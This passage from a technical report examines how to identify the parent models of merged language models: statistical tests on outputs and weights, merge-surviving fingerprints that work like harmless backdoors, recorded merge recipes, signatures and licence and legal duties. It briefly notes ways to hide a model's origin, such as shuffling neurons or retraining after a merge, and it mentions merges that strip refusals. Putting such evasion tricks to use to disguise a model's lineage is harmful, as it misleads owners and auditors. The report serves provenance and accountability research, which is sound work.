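These results are for fine-tuned models. Nikolić and colleagues identified the true parents mainly from uploaders' tags naming the model they fine-tuned, and they don't report results for merges separately. The test for several candidates is also poorly suited to merges. Suppose a merge agrees with one parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the other on 59%. The difference gives a z of only about 0.5, so the leading candidate isn't significantly ahead of the other and the test reports no ancestor, although both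 candidates are parents. The examiner could avoid this by testing each suspected parent separately against the controls.

### What a significant result means

Suppose an examiner gives 1,000 prompts to a target model and twenty candidates. The target agrees with one candidate on 62% of the prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 48%. If the two percentages came from independent samples, then

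z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3

where 0.55 is the average of the two rates. With twenty unrelated candidates and a 5% error level for each, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is 64% if the tests are independent. The simple Bonferroni correction divides 5% by twenty, which raises the one-sided threshold for z from about 1.6 to about 2.8. The candidate passes easily.

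The samples aren't independent, because every model gets the same prompts. A paired test uses only the prompts on which the target agrees with one of the two models but not the other. The candidate leads by 140 prompts, so z is 140 divided by the square root of the number of prompts used in the test. With these percentages, the test can't use more than 900 prompts, so z is at least 4.7 and the candidate still passes.

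A common ancestor therefore explains the 62% agreement better than luck does, but the agreement can't show whether the candidate is the target's sibling or its parent. Suppose they are siblings, and fine-tuning changed the base model's next token on 20% of the prompts for the target and 22.5% for the candidate. If those changes were independent and never produced the same new token, the siblings would agree on 0.8 × 0.775 = 62% of the prompts. If the candidate were instead the target's parent, and fine-tuning had changed its next token on 38% of the prompts, they would also agree on 62%. Testing more prompts would measure the agreement more precisely but wouldn't separate the two explanations. Agreement is also symmetric, so it can't show which model came first.

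Testing the base model would also help in this example. If the candidate and target were siblings, the base would agree with the target on 80% of the prompts. If the candidate were the target's parent, the base would probably agree with the target less often than the candidate does. But this comparison can mislead when the target is a merge, since averaging several siblings can bring the weights closer to the base than to any parent.

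Similar outputs don't even prove that two models share an ancestor. Nikolić and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which they class as separate pre-trained models, agreed on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models in that benchmark. An examiner who left models like these out of the controls could mistake two models from the same developer for parent and child.

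### A set of possible ancestors

A merge has several parents, so a method that reports only the best match will miss some of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called the Model Provenance Set, which returns a set of models instead.

Suppose a target disagrees with candidates A to E on 38%, 41%, 66%, 67% and 67% of the prompts, respectively. The examiner tests whether the disagreement rate of A, the closest candidate, is further below the group's average than luck would explain. To do this, the examiner shuffles the results among the five candidates separately for each prompt and repeats this 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate as far below the average as A, A goes into the set. The examiner repeats the test on the remaining four, and B goes into the set. C, D and E have similar rates,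 so the process stops with A and B.

Qiu and colleagues give a proof that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains all the true ancestors with at least 95% probability. The guarantee is about not missing an ancestor, so the set may also contain models that aren't ancestors. It also depends on assumptions that a merge may not meet:

- The examiner must have the true ancestors among the candidates. The method can't name a model that nobody thought to test.
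- The prompts must be independent of each other, so a thousand rewordings of one sentence would not do.
- In the proof, the true ancestors are the candidates with the lowest expected disagreement, which means that they must all tie. In the example above, only A would count. If a developer merges two parents with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the weaker parent will usually disagree with the merge more often. The method may still find it, but the proof doesn't cover it.
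- The unrelated candidates must look about equally distant from the target, because the process stops when the remaining candidates are indistinguishable. If one of them is a little closer, enough prompts should make that difference significant too, and the set would grow.

Qiu and colleagues tested 455 models, mostly below 3 billion parameters, with 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set their method returned contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. However, the two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tuning, and the other 48 candidates were unrelated models, so the test included neither merges nor siblings.

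In the same experiments, later fine-tuning weakened the evidence. Models agreed most with their parents. Their next-token agreement with their grandparents was lower and overlapped more with their agreement with unrelated models. Comparing the meaning of the responses, using numerical representations from another language model, distinguished grandparents from unrelated models better.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the probability from the first round of shuffling as a "Non-Infringement Score". It averaged above 0.85 when no ancestor was among the candidates and close to zero when one was. But a high score only means that no candidate stood out, and a parent with a small merge coefficient might not. A developer accused of copying a model therefore shouldn't be able to clear themselves with this score alone.

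A developer who still has the training records of a suspected ancestor can run a more rigorous test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of whether a suspect model was trained independently of the developer's model. The tests use the order of the documents in the developer's training run. Few developers publish that order, although they could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also need either many tokens from the suspect model or several newly trained models for comparison.

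### Comparing weights

An examiner who has the weights can be much more certain that two models are related, because models built from the same base share its neuron order, while independently trained models don't share one.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. For each layer, the test matches every neuron in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, using each neuron once, and checks whether the matched neurons are in the same positions. If the layer had four neurons, two independent models would have all their matched neurons in the same positions with a probability of 1 in 24, because four neurons can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the test combines the results from all the layers, so independent models are extremely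 unlikely to match as closely as related models do.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in its original training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, was related to Llama 2 70B. The test found no relationship between two models they trained on the same data from different random starting weights, so similar training data alone doesn't trigger it.

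Outputs were less reliable evidence of ancestry in the same experiment. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but on one measure of the difference between next-token probabilities, it was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were. Conversely, when a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, the two models' outputs may become similar while their weights remain independent, so a weight test would not detect that the answers had been used.

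Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's neurons, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version for the usual layer design, in which every neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Anyone who shuffles one set should have to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working. The examiner matches neurons between the two models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it showed no sign of systematic false alarms on 141 pairs of independent models. It still detected the relationship between related models after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch.

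The second version can also compare individual layers of models with different architectures. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. With the basic test, they also found parts of Mistral 7B in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model with only some layers from Mistral. These results are good evidence that an examiner could trace a layer-stacked model. If nobody has trained the stack further, its layers should be identical to those of its parents.

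For merged models, these tests mostly establish only the weakest of the four claims. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a model's ancestor from its sibling. A merge of three Llama 2 models should test as related to every other Llama 2 model, including thousands that weren't used in the merge.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to sort models into families from their weights and then recover which models descend from which. It assumes that each model in a family, apart from the base, was fine-tuned from one other model. A merged model breaks this assumption because it has more than one parent, and the recovered tree has to leave out at least one of them.

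### Finding the parents in a mixture

Distances between weights provide more information about a merge. Suppose several siblings have task vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions, as Ilharco and colleagues found was roughly true for image models. The table gives the distance from an equal average of n siblings to other models.

| Parents in the merge | To the base model | To each parent | To a sibling that isn't a parent |
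|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

As the number of parents grows, the merge moves towards the base model, and its parents become harder to tell from other siblings. With ten parents, the merge is at a distance of 0.95 from each parent and 1.05 from each other sibling. That difference would be hard to detect from a few thousand next-token choices, but an examiner can measure it precisely across billions of weights.

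A real merge shows part of this pattern. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merged a model that understands images and text with a version of it adapted to control robots. Across 602 weight matrices, the merge was closer to each parent than the parents were to each other. This wouldn't prove by itself that a model is a merge, because the common base of two sibling models is normally also closer to each of them than they are to each other.

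An examiner who has the base model and the right candidates can also estimate the merging coefficients. In the four-weight example from the start, the task vectors were (0.4, 0, −0.1, 0.2) for A and (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.3) for B. Merging them by task arithmetic changed the base by (0.1, 0.2, −0.05, 0.25). Only B changed weight 2, by 0.4, and the merge changed it by 0.2, so B's coefficient must be 0.5. Only A changed weight 3, and the same calculation gives A a coefficient of 0.5. These coefficients also reproduce the changes to weights 1 and 4 exactly, which is strong evidence that the guess about the parents is right.

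*modelDNA* (2026) applies this idea to full-sized models. It keeps a small sample of weights from each known model, always from the same positions, and finds the mixture of parents that best fits the same sample from the merged model. About 500,000 sampled weights are enough for a merge of 7-billion-parameter models. The method suits weighted averages and SLERP, which is almost a straight-line average when the parents are closely related.

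DARE and TIES are harder, because they don't apply the same coefficients to every weight. The paper argues that this leaves an unexplained remainder but doesn't bias the estimated coefficients. That is reasonable for DARE, because the effects of its random deletions cancel out on average. It is less convincing for TIES, which systematically favours larger changes. In the four-weight example, TIES treated A and B alike, but the best-fitting coefficients are 1.11 for A and 0.61 for B, and they reproduce weights 2 and 4 badly. Four weights are too few to judge the method, but a real merge could have the same problem if its parents' task vectors differ greatly in size.

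The remainder is also hard to interpret, because TIES, an undeclared parent or fine-tuning after the merge can each leave one. An examiner might therefore be confident that A and B are parents without knowing what else happened to the model.

Even a perfect fit can't establish a model's full history. Suppose somebody averages models A and B to make M, then averages M with C. The result contains a quarter of A, a quarter of B and half of C. Merging the three directly with those coefficients gives the same weights, apart from rounding. No test of the finished model could distinguish these two recipes, although its parents are M and C in the first and A, B and C in the second.

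### Fingerprints designed to survive merging

A developer can make a model easier to identify later by planting a *fingerprint* before releasing it. This is a secret prompt that makes the model give an answer other models would not give. It works like a harmless backdoor, so merging can weaken it. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) describes a fingerprint that survives merging.

The developer doesn't know which models other people will merge with theirs, so Yamabe and colleagues used the base model as a stand-in. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights and θ for those of the developer's model. The method has two steps:

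1. Choose a secret answer, such as "transformer", and search for a prompt that makes a diluted version of the model, θ₀ + 0.3(θ − θ₀), likely to give it. The search also keeps the base model from giving the same answer. The resulting prompt is mostly gibberish.
2. Adjust the developer's weights until an even more diluted version, θ₀ + 0.1(θ − θ₀), gives the answer. This needed only 18 updates, because the search had already found a prompt that nearly worked.

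Both steps together took less than ten minutes. Fingerprinting changed WizardMath's scores on ten benchmarks by only 0.15 points on average. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the secret prompt several times and counts how often the reply starts with the secret answer.

Yamabe and colleagues put a fingerprint into WizardMath and merged it with Meta's chat model in different proportions. Both were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The fingerprint was still detectable when WizardMath made up only 10% of the merged model. Two earlier kinds of fingerprint almost disappeared when WizardMath's share was 50% or less, even where the merged model still performed well.

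Several parents can carry separate fingerprints. In a three-way merge, Yamabe and colleagues put one in WizardMath and another in the chat model. When the models had equal shares, the secret prompts for both fingerprints worked every time. When they reduced WizardMath's share to 10%, its fingerprint still worked in 93% of attempts with task arithmetic and 100% with TIES.

They then merged WizardMath with up to six other models in equal shares. WizardMath's fingerprint mostly survived, but it disappeared from the TIES merge when they added the seventh model, Swallow-7B, which had undergone continued pre-training to learn Japanese. Swallow's large weight changes may have outweighed the small ones that held the fingerprint when TIES chose a sign for each parameter.

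The fingerprint also still worked every time after ordinary fine-tuning on a set of instructions, compared with 34% of the time for an earlier method. It survived the removal of half of the model's weights, but not 60%. Yamabe and colleagues report fine-tuning and merging separately, so these results don't show whether a fingerprint would survive if somebody merged the model at a 10% share and then trained the merged model further. They also say the fingerprint is unlikely to pass to a model trained on the original's answers, because ordinary prompts never trigger it.

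A fingerprint can distinguish an ancestor from its siblings, which comparing answers can't do. WizardMath's siblings come from the same base model but don't have its fingerprint. None of the seven other models that Yamabe and colleagues tested gave the secret answer. A positive result still does not show that WizardMath was a direct parent, because the merged model could have inherited the fingerprint from another model built on WizardMath.

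A failed check is weaker evidence, because the model may never have contained WizardMath or the fingerprint may not have survived. Fingerprint checks also can't help with models that developers released without a fingerprint, which include almost all the parents discussed so far.

The developer also has to show that the secret existed before the dispute. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could use a computer search to find a prompt that makes somebody else's model produce a chosen answer, then call it a fingerprint. A signed and dated record of the prompt and answer, made before the model's release, would rule this out.

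## How declared origins can be recorded and checked

If a developer keeps a good record of a merge, an examiner does not have to work out the parent models from the merged weights. Anyone who has the parents and the full recipe can check the record by repeating the merge, often within minutes, and comparing the result with the released model. Checking a developer's account of how a language model was trained in the same way would be expensive, because it would mean repeating the training.

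### What the record has to contain

Many people merge models with a free program, Arcee AI's *mergekit*. It reads a short configuration file that specifies the method, the models or layers, the coefficients and the numerical precision. This file contains most of what an examiner needs to rebuild the merge.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and file hashes of the base model and every parent | An uploader may have replaced the files since the merge |
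| Method, coefficients and all other settings | Rounding a coefficient from 0.3714 to 0.37 changes the weights |
| Merging software and its version | Two programs can use different formulas for TIES |
| Numerical precision | The same calculation rounds to different numbers |
| Random seed, for methods such as DARE | The rebuilt merge drops different entries |
| Tokenizer settings | The merge may treat words missing from one parent differently |
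| Anything done after the merge | Fine-tuning or compression changes the weights again |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If a parent model disappears from the internet, as Marcoroni-7B-v3 did, anyone who kept a copy can use the recorded hash to show that it is the right file.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matters when the parents have different vocabularies. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit uses the base model's weights for that token, those of the only model that has it, or an average. The developer can override these choices.

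The final coefficients of an evolved merge are enough to rebuild it, even without the search log. A routed system is harder to record if some of its models run on another company's servers. The developer can write down the name of each of these models and the date, but has no files to hash, and the company could change the models without telling anyone.

### Rebuilding a declared merge

Suppose a developer declares that a model is a task-arithmetic merge of A and B. An examiner can check this in four steps:

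1. Download the base model and the parents, compute their hashes and compare them with the recorded ones.
2. Run the recorded configuration with the recorded version of the software.
3. Compare the rebuilt weights with the released weights. Comparing whole files can give a false alarm, because two files can store the same weights in a different order.
4. If the weights differ, look at where and by how much.

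Very small differences spread over the whole model often come from rounding. In the four-weight example, task arithmetic gave 1.1 for weight 1, which rounds to 1.1015625 in bfloat16 and about 1.0996 in float16, both 16-bit formats. A mismatch of this size doesn't suggest that the developer lied about the parents. Large differences confined to a few layers would be more suspicious, because somebody may have edited those layers or taken them from another model.

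An exact match shows that the declared parents and recipe are enough to produce the released weights, but not how the parents were made. A developer could train a model on stolen data, upload it under another name, and then truthfully declare it as a parent. The examiner would need a record for that model too, and for each of its ancestors back to the base model.

### Missing seeds and later training

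Without the seed, an examiner can't tell which entries DARE deleted. When DARE deletes half of the entries, A's three non-zero entries and B's three can survive in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A model with billions of weights has far too many combinations to try. An examiner could try popular seeds such as 0 and 42, but this works only if the developer used one of them. Arcee AI does not list a seed among the main elements of a configuration file, although some users add one.

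The examiner can still test the declaration without the seed. If both coefficients are 0.5 and DARE deletes half of the entries, A contributes either 0 or 0.4 to weight 1, and B either 0 or −0.2. The base value is 1.0, so the merged weight must be 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. A released value of 1.1 would contradict the record. In a real model, rounding would make some of these values indistinguishable, but an examiner could check billions of weights this way.

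Fine-tuning after the merge can change every weight slightly, which defeats both this test and the exact comparison. The examiner then has to estimate how well the declared parents explain the result. *modelDNA* finds the best-fitting mixture of candidate parents and measures how much closer it comes to the model than the best single parent does. The score is the fraction of the single parent's mismatch that the mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge fine-tuned afterwards about 0.4, and a non-merged sibling of one of the candidates about 0.25. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, so the margin between detecting a fine-tuned merge and raising a false alarm is small.

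This method has been tested against published merge recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes two parents in proportions that vary by layer. The fit scored 0.78 and recovered the published curve for the attention weights with a correlation of 0.999. For Monarch-7B, a DARE-TIES merge with published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The declared coefficients were evidently right, but the fit scored only 0.219 because DARE had added noise and two of the parents were very similar. The tool therefore labelled the result ambiguous and could not certify that the model was a merge.

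A developer who plans to fine-tune a merge can avoid most of this difficulty by publishing the merged weights first. Anyone can then rebuild the merge exactly and has to trust the developer only about the training step.

### What the existing kinds of record establish

Developers can already record a model's origins in several ways. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide to the documentation page that accompanies each model, describes a field called `base_model`. For a merge, the uploader lists the names of two or more parent models in this field. The guide's examples include no versions or hashes. The field's name can also cause confusion, because in a mergekit file `base_model` means the model from which some methods calculate task vectors.

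Some uploaders also publish the recipe. The 14.5-gigabyte repository for *RandomMergeWEIGHTEDv2-7B-DARETIES*, by jsfs11, includes the model's 423-byte mergekit configuration. One of the model's three listed parents, Monarch-7B, is itself a merge, so rebuilding the model from models that aren't merges would take at least two recipes. A single mergekit file can describe several stages of merging, but that helps only if the same developer carries out all the stages or copies in the earlier ones.

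Users sometimes have to ask an uploader to list a merged model's parents. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, a user called thesunday proposed adding the parents to a released merge's page so that people could trace its genealogy, and the uploader accepted.

A digital signature lets a clinic check that nobody has changed a model's files since the developer signed them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list, so changing any file makes the check fail. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the person checking the model also supplies the identity they expect the signer to have. However, anyone can discard a model's signature and sign the model again under their own name, and the new signature would be valid even though they didn't make the model. The format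 also accepts self-signed certificates, which prove little about the signer's identity unless the clinic already knows whose certificate it is.

The format has an optional section for extra fields, which could eventually hold the parents' hashes and the recipe. OpenSSF says support for this is still to come. Signing those fields would prevent the signer from quietly changing the declaration later, but it wouldn't prove that the declaration was true.

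A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their licences and origins. The two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have parts for AI. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPDX's developers are extending it to represent models, datasets and the relationships between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origins and licence obligations. A company could use these lists to find every product that contains a certain parent model, but only if each developer along the way had named that parent.

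| Record | What it can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Parent field on Hugging Face | Which parents the uploader declared | Whether the list is true and complete, and which versions the uploader used |
| Merge configuration | A recipe that others can test | Whether the recipe produced these weights, until somebody rebuilds them |
| Digital signature | That the files haven't changed since a certain key or identity signed them | Who made the model, and from what |
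| Bill of materials | The declared components and licences, in a standard form | Whether the declarations are true and complete |

None of these records shows that a model behaves safely. An abliterated model can have a correct list of parents, an exact recipe and a valid signature.

Some newer systems generate the record during the work itself, so it depends less on what the developer chooses to declare. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several. AIBoMGen, for example, produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the files involved. Others use secure hardware to attest to what a computer did. These systems would help less with merging than with training, because others can already check a merge by repeating it. Among merges, they would be most useful for those with secret parents or with training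 afterwards.

### How complete and accurate the records are

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. The rest may include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, so a missing label doesn't necessarily mean the uploader is hiding something. Nobody knows how many of the unlabelled models have a parent.

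In the largest study of model family trees, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models. They counted only the relationships that uploaders had declared, and found chains of descent almost 40 generations long. A derived model's documentation page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have pages labelled as automatically generated.

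Estimates of how many models have a documentation page differ widely. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without one at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. The site's growth can't explain the gap. Even if half of 1.5 million models had pages in early 2025 and every model added since then had one, the total would be well below the 1.25 million pages that Laufer and colleagues collected. The two groups probably counted pages differently.

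Automatically generated bills of materials have similar gaps. Erfan and colleagues used a standard tool to produce one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7. Of these bills, 73% included a licence, 39% included training datasets, and 17% included technical limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description.

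Some of the gaps may be due to the tool missing information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although such a statement is a standard part of a documentation page. Erfan and colleagues also report no field for parent models, so a merge could get the same score whether or not its uploader named its parents.

These studies measured whether information was present, not whether it was true, so it is still unclear how often the declared parents of a merge are the real ones. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard complained about merges labelled as trained models, but complaints don't give a rate. Researchers could measure one by rebuilding 1,000 merges that have published recipes and no random step, then counting how many match the originals. At four minutes per merge, this would take less than three days on one machine.

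Evidence about merges is thin. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their main comparison of related models because a merge has more than one parent. They also found merges much rarer than other kinds of derived model. Horwitz and colleagues report that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among image models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied on people to record derivations by hand from documentation pages, repositories and papers. The instructions for this work covered merging but asked for the name of "the base model", which leaves no obvious place for a second parent. *Model Maps* (2026), a proposal for documenting ancestry in more detail, also used manual work to trace 15 model families.

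### Who is responsible for a merge

The European Union's AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and summarise its training data, among other duties. If somebody else modifies the model, either the original provider or the modifier could be responsible for the result. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.) As a rule of thumb, the guidelines presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the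 threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Merging three models with 8 billion parameters each takes roughly 10¹¹ operations, less than a hundred-billionth of the lower threshold. Even an evolutionary search is far below it. The search for the Japanese mathematics model needed about 1.07 million answers. If each answer involved 500 tokens, and each token took two operations per parameter, the total would be about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, several thousand times less than the threshold. It is also doubtful that running a model to score it counts as training.

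A regulator could count the training of the other parents, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than pre-training, so most merges would remain below the threshold unless a parent had gone through very long continued training. Whoever did that training might already be a provider under the compute test. Somebody who then merged that model with a sibling would become one only if the parent's training counted towards the merge.

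The compute test is only an "indicative criterion", according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A merge that greatly increased a model's capabilities, or removed the refusals of a model with systemic risk, could arguably be a significant change even though it used very little compute. The person merging the models would then have to judge significance without a numerical threshold. They would also have to decide which parent counts as the original model, since the test is defined for only one.

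Even if someone who merges models becomes a provider, their documentation might not reveal much about the merge. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a modifier has to document only the additional compute and data. A merge adds almost none of either, though a sensible regulator would expect the documentation to name the parent models. If the model has systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on all the duties that come with that risk.

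A company that merges versions of its own model is not subject to the compute threshold, which applies only to modifications made by others. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat the original provider's later development as part of the same model's life cycle.

In most cases, the person who makes a merge probably doesn't become a provider under the compute test, and the providers of the original models haven't tested the combination. A clinic that uses the merge shouldn't assume that any provider has taken responsibility for how the merge behaves. The clinic could also have duties of its own, because the Act has separate rules for systems built on AI models.

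### How the parents' licences combine

A merge contains weights from all of its parents, so its developer should assume that every parent's licence applies. If one parent is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and the other's licence forbids commercial use, the merge can't be used commercially. If a parent's licence forbids sharing modified versions, nobody may publish the merge. Share-alike licences require modified versions to carry the same licence, so there may be no lawful way to publish a merge of models with different share-alike licences.

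The base model's terms matter too. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses. Labelling a Gemma fine-tune "Apache 2.0" doesn't remove those conditions. Someone who merges two fine-tunes labelled this way could break the Gemma licence without knowing it applies, because neither model's page lists it.

Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 recorded parent–child links, usually towards looser terms. Recorded changes away from the Gemma licence were most often to Apache 2.0 and MIT, both permissive licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that software projects also loosen the terms of the models they use. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, it dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence.

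Conflicts also arise without relabelling. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports at least one licence conflict in 52% of the software supply chains it examined. The conflicts between models and their base models mainly involved permissive licences and the special licences that AI companies write for their models. Those special licences are widespread. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 models it examined had permissive licences, but 21.2% had restrictions on use, counting Gemma's separate policy.

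Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, but they still require anyone who redistributes a model to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. A 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. A developer who wants to comply may therefore find no licence text or copyright notice to copy from the parent models' pages. If the parents are recorded, the developer can at least ask their owners for what is missing.

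### Whether lineage records should be mandatory

A platform or a government could require everyone who publishes a merge to declare its parents and recipe. This would mainly help people trace defects. When users suspected Marcoroni-7B-v3 of contamination, they had to work out by hand which popular merges descended from it. With complete records, a platform could have listed the descendants at once and warned the people using them.

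Records would also help settle disputes. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a statistical similarity between the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. *modelDNA* recounts that the group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, so no neutral party could repeat it. A dated record of Pangu's origins could have given both sides something to check, although a record written by the accused company would be convincing only if outsiders could verify parts of it.

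Requiring a basic record would put little burden on hobbyists, who make many of the merges, because mergekit already needs a tiny configuration file to run and also writes a draft documentation page. The burden would become serious if the rule required hobbyists to document the full ancestry of every parent model, analyse all the licences or pay for safety tests. Many would then have to stop publishing, or would publish somewhere without these requirements.

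A stronger objection is that dishonest uploaders could leave parents out. They can delete the configuration file, rewrite the documentation page, and fine-tune the merge a little so that no rebuild matches exactly. The complaints about mislabelled merges on the leaderboard suggest that some would. A mandate would work better if declaring a merge brought some advantage, such as a mark showing that the platform had rebuilt the model successfully. A mandate would also make it easier to act when the parents field is left empty. At present, an empty field breaks no rule, so *modelDNA* flags a page only when its claims contradict the weights.

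Companies may also object that a recipe is a trade secret, especially if it took an expensive search to find or uses a private parent. They could give the full record to an auditor and publish only the hashes. A hash reveals practically nothing about a model's weights, but it would let the auditor confirm later that the company had declared the right file. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, because they couldn't rebuild the merge themselves.

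The case is strongest for requiring a short record of the parents' versions and hashes, the configuration, the software version and the seed. The platform's upload software could fill in most of it. Full rebuilds could be limited to widely downloaded merges, since their defects would spread furthest. No study has yet tested whether such a rule would make records more accurate or just lead more uploaders to fill them in.
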